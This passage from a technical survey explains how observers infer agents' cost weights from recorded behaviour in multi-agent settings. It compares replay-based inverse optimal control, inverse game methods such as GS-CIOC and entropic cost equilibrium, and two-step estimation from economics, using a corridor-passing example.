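When the residuals are linear in the weights, a single formula gives the error in all of them. Collect the slopes in a matrix M, with one row for each of the agent's actions and one column for each weight. Each entry is the slope of one feature's total cost with respect to one action, holding everyone else's actions fixed. Let ΔM contain the parts of those slopes that pass through other agents' reactions. The true weights w* satisfy

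(M + ΔM)w* = 0

The observer leaves out ΔM and looks for weights w that bring Mw as close to zero as possible. Molloy and colleagues fix the first weight at 1 and find the rest with a pseudoinverse, a matrix that gives the least-squares solution to a set of linear equations.

The same steps work here. Let m be the first column of M, and let A contain the columns for the remaining, free weights. The least-squares estimate of the free weights is −A⁺m, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The true condition says that

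m = −A(true free weights) − ΔMw*

Substituting this into the estimate gives the true free weights plus an error, provided that no column of A is a combination of the others:

bias = A⁺ΔMw*

In the corridor, the effort weight is fixed at 1, so the only free column is −2 × shortfall, or −8.82. The dropped term is 3.53, and dividing it by −8.82 gives a bias of −0.4, as before.

This distortion is a form of omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the estimates for the remaining variables absorb its effect to the extent that those variables are correlated with it. Here the omitted variable is the reaction term. Leaving it out causes no bias if it is uncorrelated with the columns of A, but that is unlikely because both usually come from the same features. More observations don't remove the bias, because they add rows to both A and ΔM.

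The reaction term contains only the agent's existing weights, whereas an omitted variable in a regression normally has an unknown coefficient of its own. An observer who knew the other agents' reaction slopes could therefore include the reaction term without estimating any additional weights.

The formula also implies that the error can spread to features unrelated to other people. Suppose the observer watches the woman pass two men. She moves first both times, with D = 10. One man is looking at his phone, and she can see that he will not move, so she steps 5 and leaves a shortfall of 5. The other is the attentive man from before, for whom she steps 2.65 and leaves a shortfall of 4.41.

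The observer allows for the possibility that she dislikes sidestepping for some further reason, such as a dirty wall, and adds a cost of c for each unit. The true value of c is zero. Setting both slopes to zero gives

10 + c = 10w

5.29 + c = 8.82w

The solution is w = 4 and c = 30. If nobody reacts, only a steep trade-off can explain why the woman moved much less for the second man when the shortfall was nearly the same. The observer gets a perfect fit, but with four times the woman's true clearance weight and a strong wall aversion that she doesn't have.

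The simple sign rule would have predicted a clearance weight that was too low. It fails here because the reaction slope differed between the two men and the additional feature could absorb the difference. Without that feature, the observer would recover a weight of 0.82 and fit neither encounter exactly. That result is safer because the poor fit at least suggests that something is wrong with the model.

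The formula is exact for residual methods but only approximate for CIOC, whose likelihood also includes curvatures. When behaviour varies little between encounters, CIOC gives nearly the same ratios as the formula. When behaviour is noisier, the curvatures matter more and CIOC's ratios can differ from the formula's.

### Rewards that work only through someone else

A driver who sounds the horn usually benefits from how other drivers react, not from the noise itself. An observer who assumes the other drivers would have done the same anyway cannot explain why the driver honked.

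The leader who walks only to draw a chaser along is a similar case, and a small constructed example shows what happens to the weights. Agent 1 wants agent 2 to end up at position 10, so it minimizes a² + 4(b − 10)², where a is the position it moves to and b is the position agent 2 moves to. Agent 2 wants to stay close but dislikes moving, so it goes half as far, and b = a/2. Substituting this gives a² + (a − 20)², which is smallest at a = 10. Agent 1 therefore moves to 10 and agent 2 follows to 5.

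If the observer now holds b fixed at 5, the goal term, 4(b − 10)², doesn't depend on a, so its slope with respect to agent 1's action is zero. The effort term still has a slope of 20. No weight on the goal can cancel that slope, so the observer can't explain why agent 1 moved ten units.

The weights a residual method recovers here are artefacts of the normalisation. If the effort weight is fixed at 1, the residual is 20 for every goal weight, and the pseudoinverse returns the smallest goal weight, zero. If the weights must instead be non-negative and sum to one, the method can reduce the residual to zero by giving all the weight to the goal.

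Neumeyer and colleagues observed this case in a simulation in which one agent guides another. CIOC produced no gradient for the leader's weight on where the follower ended up, so the optimiser never changed that weight.

Adding features can hide the problem. If the observer adds a cost for agent 1's own distance from 20, a weight of 1 explains the behaviour exactly. The observer would conclude that agent 1 wanted to reach 20 itself, although it only went in that direction to lead agent 2. The same mistake is possible in the driving simulation by Li and colleagues, where one car tries to guide another into a target lane. The guiding car's true cost puts a weight of 8 on the other car's distance from that lane and zero on its own sideways position. If the other car's path is held fixed, only the second of these features could explain the guiding car's steering.

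In the bias formula, the goal has a column of zeros in A, and its entire effect is in ΔM. More recordings of the same kind would add more zeros.

### Crediting an agent with foreknowledge

Replay can also distort the weights when nobody reacts, because it treats the agent as if it had foreseen the others' random choices. The error was slight for the man whose sidestep varied between 30 and 50 centimetres, but it can be much larger. In another constructed game, two agents act once, at the same moment, and agent 1's reward is

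−u₁² − 3(u₁ + u₂)²

The effort weight is 1 and the interaction weight is 3. Both agents follow the maximum-entropy model, and their actions are independent and average zero. Agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 will do, so it averages over agent 2's possible actions. Its expected reward is −4u₁² plus a constant, so its actions are normally distributed with variance 1/8.

An observer who replays u₂ fits a model in which agent 1 already knew u₂ when it chose. With effort weight e and interaction weight k, that model predicts actions centred on −ku₂/(e + k) with variance 1/(2(e + k)). An agent that knew u₂ and cared about the interaction would have moved in the opposite direction to cancel part of u₂, but in the data the two actions are unrelated. As the number of observations grows, the fitted interaction weight therefore tends to 0, and the fitted effort weight rises to 4 to account for the variance.

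The size of the error depends on how unpredictable the other agent is. In the corridor with both people moving at once, the woman's average step was 37.5 centimetres and the man's was 25, and replay gave the correct clearance weight of 1. Suppose their steps vary independently around those averages. If the man's step has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a maximum-entropy fit gives the woman a clearance weight 0.97 times her effort weight. If the standard deviation is 25 centimetres, as large as his average step, the ratio falls to 0.82. The error was total in the previous game because agent 2's action was entirely unpredictable.

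When the other agent does react, an observer who uses replay also confuses cause and effect. Suppose agent 2 sees u₁ before choosing and responds with −0.4u₁ plus random noise with the same variance as u₁. Agent 1 expects this response but cannot foresee the noise. The two actions are negatively correlated because agent 2 adapts to agent 1. But the observer takes u₂ as given, so they can explain the correlation only as agent 1 adapting to agent 2. The fit gives an effort weight of 1.58 (true value 1) and an interaction weight of 0.83 (true value 3).

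Researchers had already identified this kind of error in single-agent problems where chance affects what happens next. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the standard maximum-entropy method implicitly lets an action depend on states that come after it. This causes no error if the agent can predict those states from its own actions, and Muench and colleagues note that CIOC assumes such a deterministic world. Another person's unpredictable choices violate that assumption.

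In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proposed a version of the model for information that arrives step by step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this version conditions each action only on the current state and the earlier states and actions, which are all the agent could know at that moment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same restriction to games among very large populations.

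An observer could follow this principle without modelling a full game. The observer would forecast a range of steps the man might take, using only what the woman had seen so far, and average her reward over them instead of replaying his actual path. In the one-step game, this removes the false premise that agent 1 knew u₂. But if the forecast stays the same whatever the woman does next, it still leaves out the man's reaction to her.

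## The case for inferring every agent's reward together, as a game

In the corridor, the observer can use the man's preferences to work out the reaction that replay leaves out. His clearance weight of 2/3 gives him a reaction slope of −0.4, so the observer can divide the woman's weight of 0.6, inferred using replay, by 1 − 0.4 to get the correct value of 1.

The calculation was easy because the man moved last and didn't have to anticipate anyone's reaction. If both people keep adjusting to each other, the observer can't work out one person's reward before starting on the other's. Supporters of inverse games therefore want the observer to explain the behaviour as an equilibrium and infer everyone's rewards together. Mehr and colleagues argue that the learned costs must make the recorded behaviour rational as a set of equilibrium strategies, because agents who interact no longer optimise in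 isolation. Neumeyer and colleagues add that agents generally manipulate each other to achieve their goals, and that single-agent methods fail in such cases.

Neumeyer and colleagues still think it makes sense to try a single-agent method and see whether the results look reasonable. But in the corridor, replay fitted every encounter perfectly with the wrong weight, so reasonable-looking results are weak evidence that the weights are right.

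### Adding reactions to CIOC

The method of Neumeyer and colleagues, GS-CIOC, keeps CIOC's backward recursion but gives every agent a policy. GS stands for general-sum, which means that the agents' rewards may agree, conflict or do some of each. From the woman's point of view, the man becomes part of the environment, and a partly random part, since she knows his policy but not his next action. Her value for an action becomes

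Q₁(x, u₁) = average over u₂ of [r₁(x′, u₁, u₂) + V₁(x′)]

where x is the state before both agents act, x′ is the state afterwards, and u₂ comes from the man's policy π₂(u₂ | x). V₁ is still the soft maximum of Q₁ over her own actions. Under replay, u₂ would be the recorded action and there would be nothing to average.

The average corrects two errors. It keeps the observer from assuming that the woman knew u₂ in advance, since she has to choose before she sees it. It also includes the man's reactions to her, because his policy depends on x, which her earlier actions have already changed.

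The difficulty is that his policy depends on his own Q, which depends on her policy. CIOC's approximations make this circle solvable. With quadratic rewards and linear dynamics, each policy is a bell curve whose centre depends linearly on the state. For two agents, the centres μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy

M₁₁μ₁ + M₁₂μ₂ + s₁ = 0

M₂₁μ₁ + M₂₂μ₂ + s₂ = 0

The observer measures the centres from the recorded actions. Each s is the slope of that agent's remaining reward with respect to its own action, and depends on where both agents are. M₁₂ is the change in agent 1's slope when agent 2 acts differently. The first equation uses only agent 1's reward, and the second uses only agent 2's. Solving them together gives both agents' reactions to any small displacement, so the observer doesn't need to estimate the reaction slopes separately.

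The recursion then carries these reactions one step back in time. Suppose agent 1 is slightly off its recorded position. Let C be the part of this displacement that remains at the next moment, G agent 1's own change of action, and S the resulting shift in agent 2's position. Let W hold the curvatures of agent 1's remaining reward with respect to both positions, and E the curvature of its reward for effort. Working through the recursion, the curvature of agent 1's value with respect to its own position is

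CᵀW₁₁C + GᵀEG + CᵀW₁₂S + SᵀW₂₁C + SᵀW₂₂S

If agent 2 doesn't react, S is zero and the last three terms vanish, leaving CIOC's recursion. The slope of agent 1's value also gains a similar term, S times the slope of its reward with respect to agent 2's position. This term lets GS-CIOC learn the weight a leader places on where a follower ends up, for which CIOC had no gradient.

The corridor fits this scheme as a game with two moments, in which the woman acts at the first and the man at the second. For her step a, the two methods compute

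replay: −a² − w(7.06 − a)²

GS-CIOC: −a² − 0.36w(10 − a)² + constant

Replay subtracts the man's 2.94 units from the 10 that she wants. In GS-CIOC, he makes up 40% of whatever she leaves, so 60% remains, and squaring that fraction gives 0.36. His random variation only affects the constant. At the true weight of 1, the replay formula peaks at 3.53, which is further than she went, so the observer has to lower w to 0.6 to explain her step of 2.65. The GS-CIOC formula peaks at 2.65 when w is 1.

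To fit the weights, Neumeyer and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the agents' recorded actions and adjust every weight to increase the total. Software differentiates the whole recursion automatically, so they don't have to train simulated agents by trial and error for each new set of weights. The woman's part of the total depends on both people's weights, because the 0.36 comes from the man's weight, so the observer fits his weight partly to her behaviour. This uses more information than replay does, but a wrong assumption about one person can also distort the other's weights.

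GS-CIOC works close to the recorded paths, so, like replay, it doesn't require the observer to choose an equilibrium. It also has CIOC's weakness with non-quadratic rewards. Neumeyer and colleagues found that its estimates were biased when the interaction reward was a smooth bump. But in the same simulations, GS-CIOC came much closer than CIOC to the true weights of a leader and a follower.

As with one agent, rescaling all the rewards leaves the average actions unchanged. Therefore, if the data come from a noiseless game with quadratic rewards and linear dynamics, the true rewards achieve the highest possible likelihood at any scale, though other rewards may achieve it too.

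### An equilibrium for people who make mistakes

Mehr and colleagues build their method on a definition of equilibrium. They draw on laboratory experiments in which people's choices were far from Nash equilibrium but fitted a noisy version of it, quantal response equilibrium. In that version, people choose actions with lower payoffs less often, but still sometimes choose them.

Their entropic cost equilibrium applies this idea to movement. Let Q̄ᵢ(s, a) be the total cost that agent i expects if it takes action a in state s, averaged over what the other agents might do now and everyone might do later. In equilibrium, the policy of every agent satisfies

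πᵢ(a | s) = exp(−Q̄ᵢ(s, a)) / ∫ exp(−Q̄ᵢ(s, ã)) dã

With one agent, this is the maximum-entropy model. With several, each Q̄ᵢ depends on the other agents' policies, so all the equations have to hold at the same time. The agents still choose independently at each moment, so the woman knows how the man tends to act but not what he is about to do.

Mehr and colleagues prove that these policies are exactly the feedback Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The size of the bonus acts as a temperature. A very large bonus makes the agents move at random, and a bonus of zero gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the journal version, they show that when costs are quadratic and dynamics are linear, the temperature changes the spread of each agent's actions but not their average.

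The proof means that they can compute the equilibrium with a recursion already familiar from control theory. Suppose that the state changes according to s′ = As + ΣBⱼaⱼ plus noise, and that each agent minds only its own effort. Agent i's average action is −Pᵢs plus a constant, so Pᵢ records how strongly the agent responds to each part of the state. Let Zᵢ be the curvature of its future cost and Eᵢ the curvature of its effort cost. At each moment, the response matrices solve

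(Eᵢ + BᵢᵀZᵢBᵢ)Pᵢ + BᵢᵀZᵢ(sum of BⱼPⱼ over the other agents) = BᵢᵀZᵢA

There is one such equation per agent, and every P appears in all of them. Without the sum, this is the standard equation for a single agent. The solution gives the curvature one moment earlier:

earlier Zᵢ = Jᵢ + PᵢᵀEᵢPᵢ + LᵀZᵢL

L = A − ΣBⱼPⱼ

Jᵢ is the curvature of agent i's immediate cost with respect to the state. L describes how the state evolves, including every agent's reactions to it.

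If the costs or dynamics are more complicated, Mehr and colleagues guess a set of paths, approximate the game around them, solve the approximation and move the paths towards the solution. They repeat this until the paths stop changing, and take smaller steps whenever a solution is too far from the previous guess.

To learn the weights, they match average features, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi drivers, but one agent at a time:

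new wᵢ = wᵢ − β(average features in the data − average features in the model)

where β sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the observer already has the man's weight right but starts from the woman's replayed weight of 0.6. Solving the game, and ignoring noise, the model has her stepping 1.78 units and leaving a shortfall of 4.93. The recorded shortfall was only 4.41. The update therefore raises her clearance weight, and it continues to do so until the weight reaches 1 and the predicted shortfall matches the recorded one.

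The observer has to solve the game again before updating the man's weights. Once the model predicts that the woman will step further, it also predicts that the man will step less, so his average features change even though his weights haven't. Mehr and colleagues estimate the averages by sampling trajectories from the new equilibrium, then move on to the next agent, cycling through the agents repeatedly.

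For a single agent, this update follows the gradient of the likelihood. With several agents, it does so only if the others' policies stay fixed, but those policies change when the observer solves the game again. So although matching the averages is a reasonable target, the procedure has no general guarantee of reaching it. In the simulations of Mehr and colleagues, the weights settled on the same values regardless of the starting point or which agent came first.

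### Noisy and incomplete recordings

Both of these methods model randomness in the agents' choices and assume the recording is accurate. In practice, a camera may measure distances inaccurately, or a lorry may block its view of a car. Peters and colleagues instead assume that the agents play an exact equilibrium and that the measurements are noisy.

Ordinary residual methods take the measured trajectory as given. This is risky because a small error in position can look like a burst of acceleration, and the observer then has to explain why the driver was willing to make the effort. Peters and colleagues estimate the trajectory and the weights at the same time. Let y be the measurements and h(x) what the sensors would have measured if the true state had been x. When all the measurement errors are of similar size, the problem is to

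minimise Σ‖yₜ − h(xₜ)‖² over the weights, states, actions and costates

subject to every player's optimality conditions holding exactly

The optimality conditions are the costate and gradient conditions from open-loop play, together with the dynamics. The estimated trajectory may differ from the measurements, but it must be an equilibrium for the estimated weights, at least to first order. If the sensors never measured a car's speed, the conditions help estimate it.

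Since both the weights and the trajectory are now unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns. The search is no longer convex and may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Peters and colleagues start the search from a smoothed version of the measurements, computed without considering the game.

They tested the joint method on two simulated vehicles with crossing paths, using 880 noisy recordings at 22 noise levels. For comparison, they smoothed the same recordings and applied a residual method. Both methods found the true weights without noise, but the residual method deteriorated quickly as noise increased. In 104 of the 880 cases, its weights described a game for which the solver couldn't find an equilibrium. This number rose to 218 when the observer couldn't measure speeds. The joint method had no such failures.

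Incomplete recordings can also distort the inferred weights. In one test, the observer saw only the first 10 of 25 time steps, during which one vehicle turned left well before it came near the other. The residual method treated the tenth step as the end of the encounter, so it could fit the early turn only with an extremely large penalty on closeness. It then predicted that the vehicles would rush away from each other. Peters and colleagues extended the estimated trajectory beyond the recording to where the vehicles would meet, so a modest penalty was enough to explain the turn.

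None of this accounts for reactions, because Peters and colleagues assume open-loop play. When the woman moves first, this method would also give her a clearance weight of 0.6. It improves on replay only when measurements are noisy or missing, because each player's conditions then help establish what the others did. Peters and colleagues generated their test data from open-loop equilibria, so the tests couldn't have revealed an error about reactions.

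They chose open-loop play partly because it is easier to compute. They also argue that it suits people who can't see what will happen next or don't think that far ahead, and that repeated replanning lets it capture some interaction. A driver who replans every second does respond to other cars, but if each plan treats their actions as fixed, the driver still doesn't anticipate their responses, and replay remains correct for that driver.

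### Noisy recordings of agents who react

Li and colleagues allow for both measurement noise and feedback play. They solve the game for a trial set of weights, compare the predicted path with the measurements, and work out how to change the weights to bring the two closer. They avoid imposing the optimality conditions as constraints because, in feedback play, the conditions at one moment contain the slopes of everyone's rules at later moments.

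The earlier example of a leader and a follower shows how this works. Agent 1 minimises a² + k(b − 10)², and agent 2 goes half as far, so b = a/2. For any goal weight k, agent 1's best move is

a = 20k/(4 + k)

With k = 1, the model predicts that agent 1 moves to 4 and agent 2 to 2, but the observer saw them move to 10 and 5. A small increase in k raises the predicted a by 3.2 times that amount, so the observer knows to increase k. The prediction matches the data at k = 4, the true value.

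With several moments and curved dynamics, the calculation has more steps. In each round, Li and colleagues

1. solve the game approximately from the current weights and starting state,
2. adjust the starting state to reduce the error,
3. solve the game again, and
4. adjust the weights.

The gradient is approximate. Changing the weights moves the path around which the solver approximated the game, so the approximation should change too, but Li and colleagues hold it fixed. In their simulations the error fell steadily on average, so the approximate gradient usually pointed in a useful direction.

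The method was tested on two cars, one of which guides the other into a lane. The observer missed 9 of the 40 moments and never saw the cars' speeds. The method recovered more accurate costs than the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues, and its predictions were also more accurate from new starting positions. It also outperformed the open-loop method when the follower had to avoid a third car. The data came from feedback equilibria, so the comparison shows how much using the right model helps, but not whether human drivers follow such equilibria.

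More recent methods relax other assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent's cost weights are the same in every scene. A driver may care more about clearance on a slip road than on an empty motorway. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, train a neural network that takes in the agents' past movements and a map, and returns a set of cost weights for that scene. These weights describe how an agent behaves in a particular place, so an observer can't assume that they will apply in another.

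Liu and colleagues also replace the bonus for spread-out choices with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is stronger in risky situations. In the equation for Pᵢ, this penalty acts like an additional penalty on effort, making the agent less responsive. Its strength therefore affects the reaction slopes and, through them, the weights the observer infers for everyone else.

In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) give each agent a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and treat the recorded paths as random draws from it. They object to treating each recording as a noisy view of a single best path. A walker might pass on the left 30% of the time and on the right 70%, which a bell curve around one path can't represent.

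In their model, each agent balances the expected cost of encounters with others against the cost of departing from its nominal strategy, which is how it would move alone. One network learns the nominal strategies and another learns the cost of encounters. The agents average over what the others might do, so the observer doesn't assume they know it in advance. But each agent's distribution is a best response to the others' fixed distributions. Within the planning window, no agent expects to change another's path, so the error from ignoring anticipated reactions remains.

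The method is also less useful for learning what people value, because a neural network has no clearance weight to read off. The split between the two networks is another problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey train the nominal strategy on one agent's path at a time, but those paths come from trials in which five agents were avoiding each other. The nominal strategy may therefore include some of that avoidance, in which case the method would underestimate how strongly agents prefer to avoid encounters.

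*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) covers noise in the movement itself, where the size of the disturbances depends on the state and the players' actions. In a game with quadratic costs and linear dynamics, noise of constant size doesn't change anyone's best response, but noise that grows with effort does, because it makes large movements less predictable. An observer who overlooked this noise could mistake a player's caution for a dislike of effort.

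### How much computing it takes

The running times that researchers report come from different tasks and machines, but they differ by enough to be informative.

| Method | Agents | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-CIOC (Neumeyer and colleagues) | 2 | One pass of the recursion over 500 data points | 0.16 seconds on one processor core, 0.04 on a graphics card |
| Entropic cost equilibrium (Mehr and colleagues) | 2 | Learning all the weights | About 2 hours on a laptop |
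| Entropic cost equilibrium (Mehr and colleagues) | 3 | Learning all the weights | About 26 hours on a laptop |
| Mixed strategies (Sun, Trautman and Murphey) | 5 | Training both networks | 18 minutes on a graphics card |

At the slower speed, a thousand passes of GS-CIOC would take less than three minutes. It is fast because it evaluates the likelihood at the recorded paths, without computing what the agents would do under the trial weights. Mehr and colleagues solve a game and draw samples from it at every update, and Li and colleagues solve at least two games in every round. Peters and colleagues avoid solving the game repeatedly by treating the trajectory as one more unknown, but their method is still slower than the residual method, whose search is convex.

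Mehr and colleagues also timed CIOC, which took about 24 hours. They used a general-purpose optimiser instead of Levine and Koltun's faster recursion, and had to cut the trajectories into shorter pieces, so this timing doesn't show that replay is slower than solving a game.

Computation time rises quickly with the number of agents. In the recursion of Mehr and colleagues, each agent has its own matrix Zᵢ, which covers the positions of all the agents. N agents therefore need N matrices, each with sides proportional to N. Multiplying matrices takes time proportional to the cube of their side, so the total time grows roughly as N⁴. Going from two agents to three should multiply it by about five. In practice, one iteration of the game solver went from 9.5 milliseconds to 63.3, nearly seven times as long. Learning the weights took 13 times as long, partly because each round also has to update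 an additional agent.

Neumeyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about their own method. They expect the computation it requires to grow with the "faculty" of the number of agents, which probably means the factorial, and they equate this with the number of possible interactions. But their equations link agents only in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while the factorial of ten is about 3.6 million, so the computation should grow much more slowly than they expect.

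The mixed-strategy method scales better. It compares each agent's sample trajectories with those of every other agent, so the work grows with the number of pairs of agents. With five agents and 200 samples each, one pass takes 800,000 comparisons. Sun, Trautman and Murphey report 0.08 seconds per time step for planning, compared with 0.20 seconds for a standard game solver.

Even so, nobody could include every pedestrian in a station in these games. Neumeyer and colleagues suggest modelling only each agent's nearest neighbours. When Mehr and colleagues applied their method to recordings of cars joining a motorway in China, they treated the joining car and the car behind it as players and the car in front as an obstacle. The driver in front has little reason to react to a car joining from behind, so replaying that car's recorded path probably added little bias to the inferred weights.

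## Two compromises between the obstacle and the game

Two methods are less crude than replay and take less computation than solving a game. The observer can estimate how the man responds to the woman and treat his responses as part of her surroundings, like a door that opens as she approaches. Alternatively, the observer can assume that a single planner moves both people. Either method only requires solving ordinary single-agent problems.

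### Fixing the rule instead of the path

Replay holds the man's step at 2.94 units wherever the woman might have gone. The observer could instead hold his rule fixed at b = 0.4(10 − a), so that if she had stepped 3 units instead of 2.65, he would have stepped 2.8. Substituting this rule into her cost gives a² + 0.36w(10 − a)², and the observer again recovers w = 1. The rule restores the missing reaction term because her step now changes the shortfall through his response as well as directly. GS-CIOC reached the same formula by calculating his rule from his inferred reward, but here the observer learns the rule by watching him and doesn't need his reward. He might be following a habit that serves no purpose, as long as the woman knows what the habit is.

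The same substitution works over many moments. If the man's actions follow the rule u₂ = K₂x, linear dynamics become

xₜ₊₁ = (A + B₂K₂)xₜ + B₁u₁

which is a single-agent problem with a different A. Replay would leave A alone and add the recorded B₂u₂ as a fixed push at each moment.

Some researchers assume that the observer already knows the agents' policies. Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012) show in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems* that the observer can then solve for each agent's reward separately, much as it would for a single agent. Köpf and colleagues (2017) studied games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs and, according to Peters and colleagues, assumed that the feedback policies of all players but one were known, which again left a single-player problem.

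Usually the observer has to estimate the rules. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) estimates them by least squares, regressing each player's actions on the state. It then substitutes the estimated rules into the dynamics and the features, and fits the weights using CIOC's approximation. In the paper's simulation, two players tilt the same beam to control a ball rolling along it. Without measurement noise, the method gave the first player a weight of 19.4 on the ball's position (true value 20) and the second a weight of 9.1 on the beam's angle (true value 10). But it gave the first player a weight of −0.4 on the angle instead of 1, which would mean that player prefers a tilted beam.

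The fitted model still predicted the motion to within 1.3% of its peak values. Inga and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased, but they use "unbiased" to mean that the fitted model produces the right expected costs, not that it has the right weights.

People don't follow exact rules, so an observer may need to average over what the other agents might do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) do this with multi-agent marginal Q-learning, which learns, for each agent, the value of an action averaged over the other agents' policies. While those policies stay fixed, this average is the Q-function of a single-agent problem, so single-agent methods apply.

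Using one sampled action of the other agent instead of averaging over all its actions takes less computation but introduces a bias, because the soft maximum of a noisy value is too high on average. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability. The soft maximum then averages 0.81, but the soft maximum of the average values is 0.69. If the sample is the action the other agent actually took, the observer again assumes the first agent knew that action in advance. Haynam and colleagues tested their method only on simulated experts.

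Fixing a rule can also miss a reaction if the rule changes. Suppose the man learns over several days that the woman gives way, and starts to step aside less. She might then walk more assertively today to get more room tomorrow. To capture this, the observer would have to include their past encounters in the state, so that the man's rule could depend on them.

### Two-step estimation in economics

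Economists developed a similar approach for firms, starting with methods for a single decision-maker. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) describes a manager who decides each period whether to keep an ageing machine or replace it. The direct way to infer the manager's costs is to solve the manager's decision problem for each trial set of costs and compare the predicted choices with the real ones.

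*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) avoids the repeated solving by using how often each option is chosen. In a maximum-entropy model, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the manager replaces 20% of five-year-old machines and keeps the rest, replacing is worth 1.39 units less than keeping, because log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Hotz and Miller used their method to study parents' decisions about contraception.

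Bajari and colleagues extend the idea to several firms. They first estimate each firm's decision rule by regressing its actions, such as investment, on the state of the market. In equilibrium, firms have correct beliefs about one another, so the estimated rules also describe what each firm expects its rivals to do. They then look for profit parameters under which no firm could have gained by changing its rule while its rivals kept theirs.

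If profits are linear in the parameters θ, firm i's expected total is θᵀWᵢ, where Wᵢ lists the expected total of each feature. Let σᵢ be the firm's estimated rule, σ₋ᵢ its rivals' rules and σ′ᵢ any alternative rule. The parameters should satisfy

θᵀWᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ θᵀWᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

for every alternative. Bajari and colleagues estimate each W by simulating the market, and can reuse it for any θ. They then choose the θ that violates the inequalities least.

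The corridor shows why it matters that the rivals keep their rules and not their actions. Suppose the observer compares the woman's step of 2.65 with two alternatives. Each comparison puts a limit on her clearance weight:

| Alternative step | Limit if his rule stays fixed | Limit if his path stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | w is at least 0.91 | w is at least 0.54 |
| 3.0 | w is at most 1.09 | w is at most 0.67 |

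Only the range with his rule fixed contains the true weight of 1. If the alternatives were closer to 2.65, that range would shrink towards 1 and the other towards 0.6.

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, search for the most profitable deviations instead of choosing a list of alternatives. They pick the parameters that minimise the total the players could gain by each deviating alone. With his rule fixed and a clearance weight of 0.6, for example, the woman could have reduced her cost by 0.92 by stepping only 1.78 units, so 0.6 cannot be right. At a weight of 1, she could not have reduced it at all. Goktas and colleagues prove that this search is efficient for a large class of games, provided the observer knows the players' strategies. If the observer has only samples of play, they also search for an equilibrium that reproduces the samples,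 which again means solving an inverse game.

Two-step estimation never requires the observer to compute an equilibrium, which can avoid a lot of computation. Inga Charaja (2020), in *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, cites a simple example in which inferring the costs by trial and error meant solving 388 games. Bajari and colleagues designed their method to handle continuous choices as well as discrete ones, so it could apply to steps and steering, although Inga Charaja describes it as limited to discrete choices.

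The observer doesn't have to choose between equilibria either, as long as all the data come from the same one. If some pairs of walkers follow one convention and other pairs follow another, a regression that pools their data will estimate an average rule that nobody follows.

### Responses that the data rarely show

Any error in the estimated rules carries over to the weights. Pakes et al. (2007), who estimate models of firms entering and leaving markets, treat their first-step estimates as true values in the second step. If an observer in the corridor does the same with an estimated reaction slope ŝ, the woman's recovered weight is

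recovered weight = 0.6/(1 + ŝ)

When the true slope is −0.4, the correct weight is 1. An estimated slope of −0.2 gives a weight of 0.75, and an estimate of −0.6 gives 1.5. The two errors are the same size, but the recovered weights average 1.125, so random errors in the slope make the weight too high on average. Bajari and colleagues warn about this kind of bias in small samples, though in their simulations the method worked well even with fairly small data sets.

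The observer needs more encounters if the woman's steps vary less. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the man's steps vary by 5 centimetres for reasons unrelated to hers. After 100 encounters, the standard error of the slope is 0.25. A slope one standard error too high or too low would give a weight of 0.71 or 1.71. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 2,500 encounters. If she always took the same step, no number of encounters would show how he responds to a different one.

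Measurement errors cause a different problem. If the errors in measuring the woman's step vary as much as the step itself, the estimated slope halves to −0.2. The observer then gets a weight of 0.75 when using average steps in the second stage, which is partway back to replay's 0.6.

Inga and colleagues found that noise caused larger errors when the players reacted to each other. With a signal about 32 times as powerful as the noise, the largest error in the predicted motion was 36% of the peak value, compared with 5.5% for their open-loop method on open-loop data. The additional regression may explain much of the difference, but the two methods were applied to different trajectories.

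More data won't help if something the observer overlooks affects both people. On days when they both want more clearance, perhaps because of a flu outbreak, both step further. In the corridor example, if only the desired clearance varies, the man steps 1.11 units further for each additional unit of the woman's step. An observer who leaves the desired clearance out of the regression would estimate a slope of +1.11 and a weight of 0.28, even further from the truth than replay's 0.6. Including the desired clearance wouldn't help either, because her step is always the same fraction of it, so the regression can't separate their effects.

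The observer needs something that changes her step without giving the man another reason to change his, such as a puddle that only she can see. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that two-step methods have trouble with persistent market conditions that the economist can't observe.

Responses to unusual behaviour are the hardest to estimate. Hotz and Miller's frequencies come from occasions when the state was the same or similar. If people in a corridor almost always step aside, the data contain almost no examples of the man responding to someone walking straight at him. The fitted line predicts that he would step 40 centimetres, but he might stop or jump out of the way.

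Residual methods and CIOC need only the slope of his rule near the recorded path, but methods that compare very different paths also need the rule far from it. An inverse game would predict his response from his inferred reward, which may be better than extrapolating linearly if the reward has the right features.

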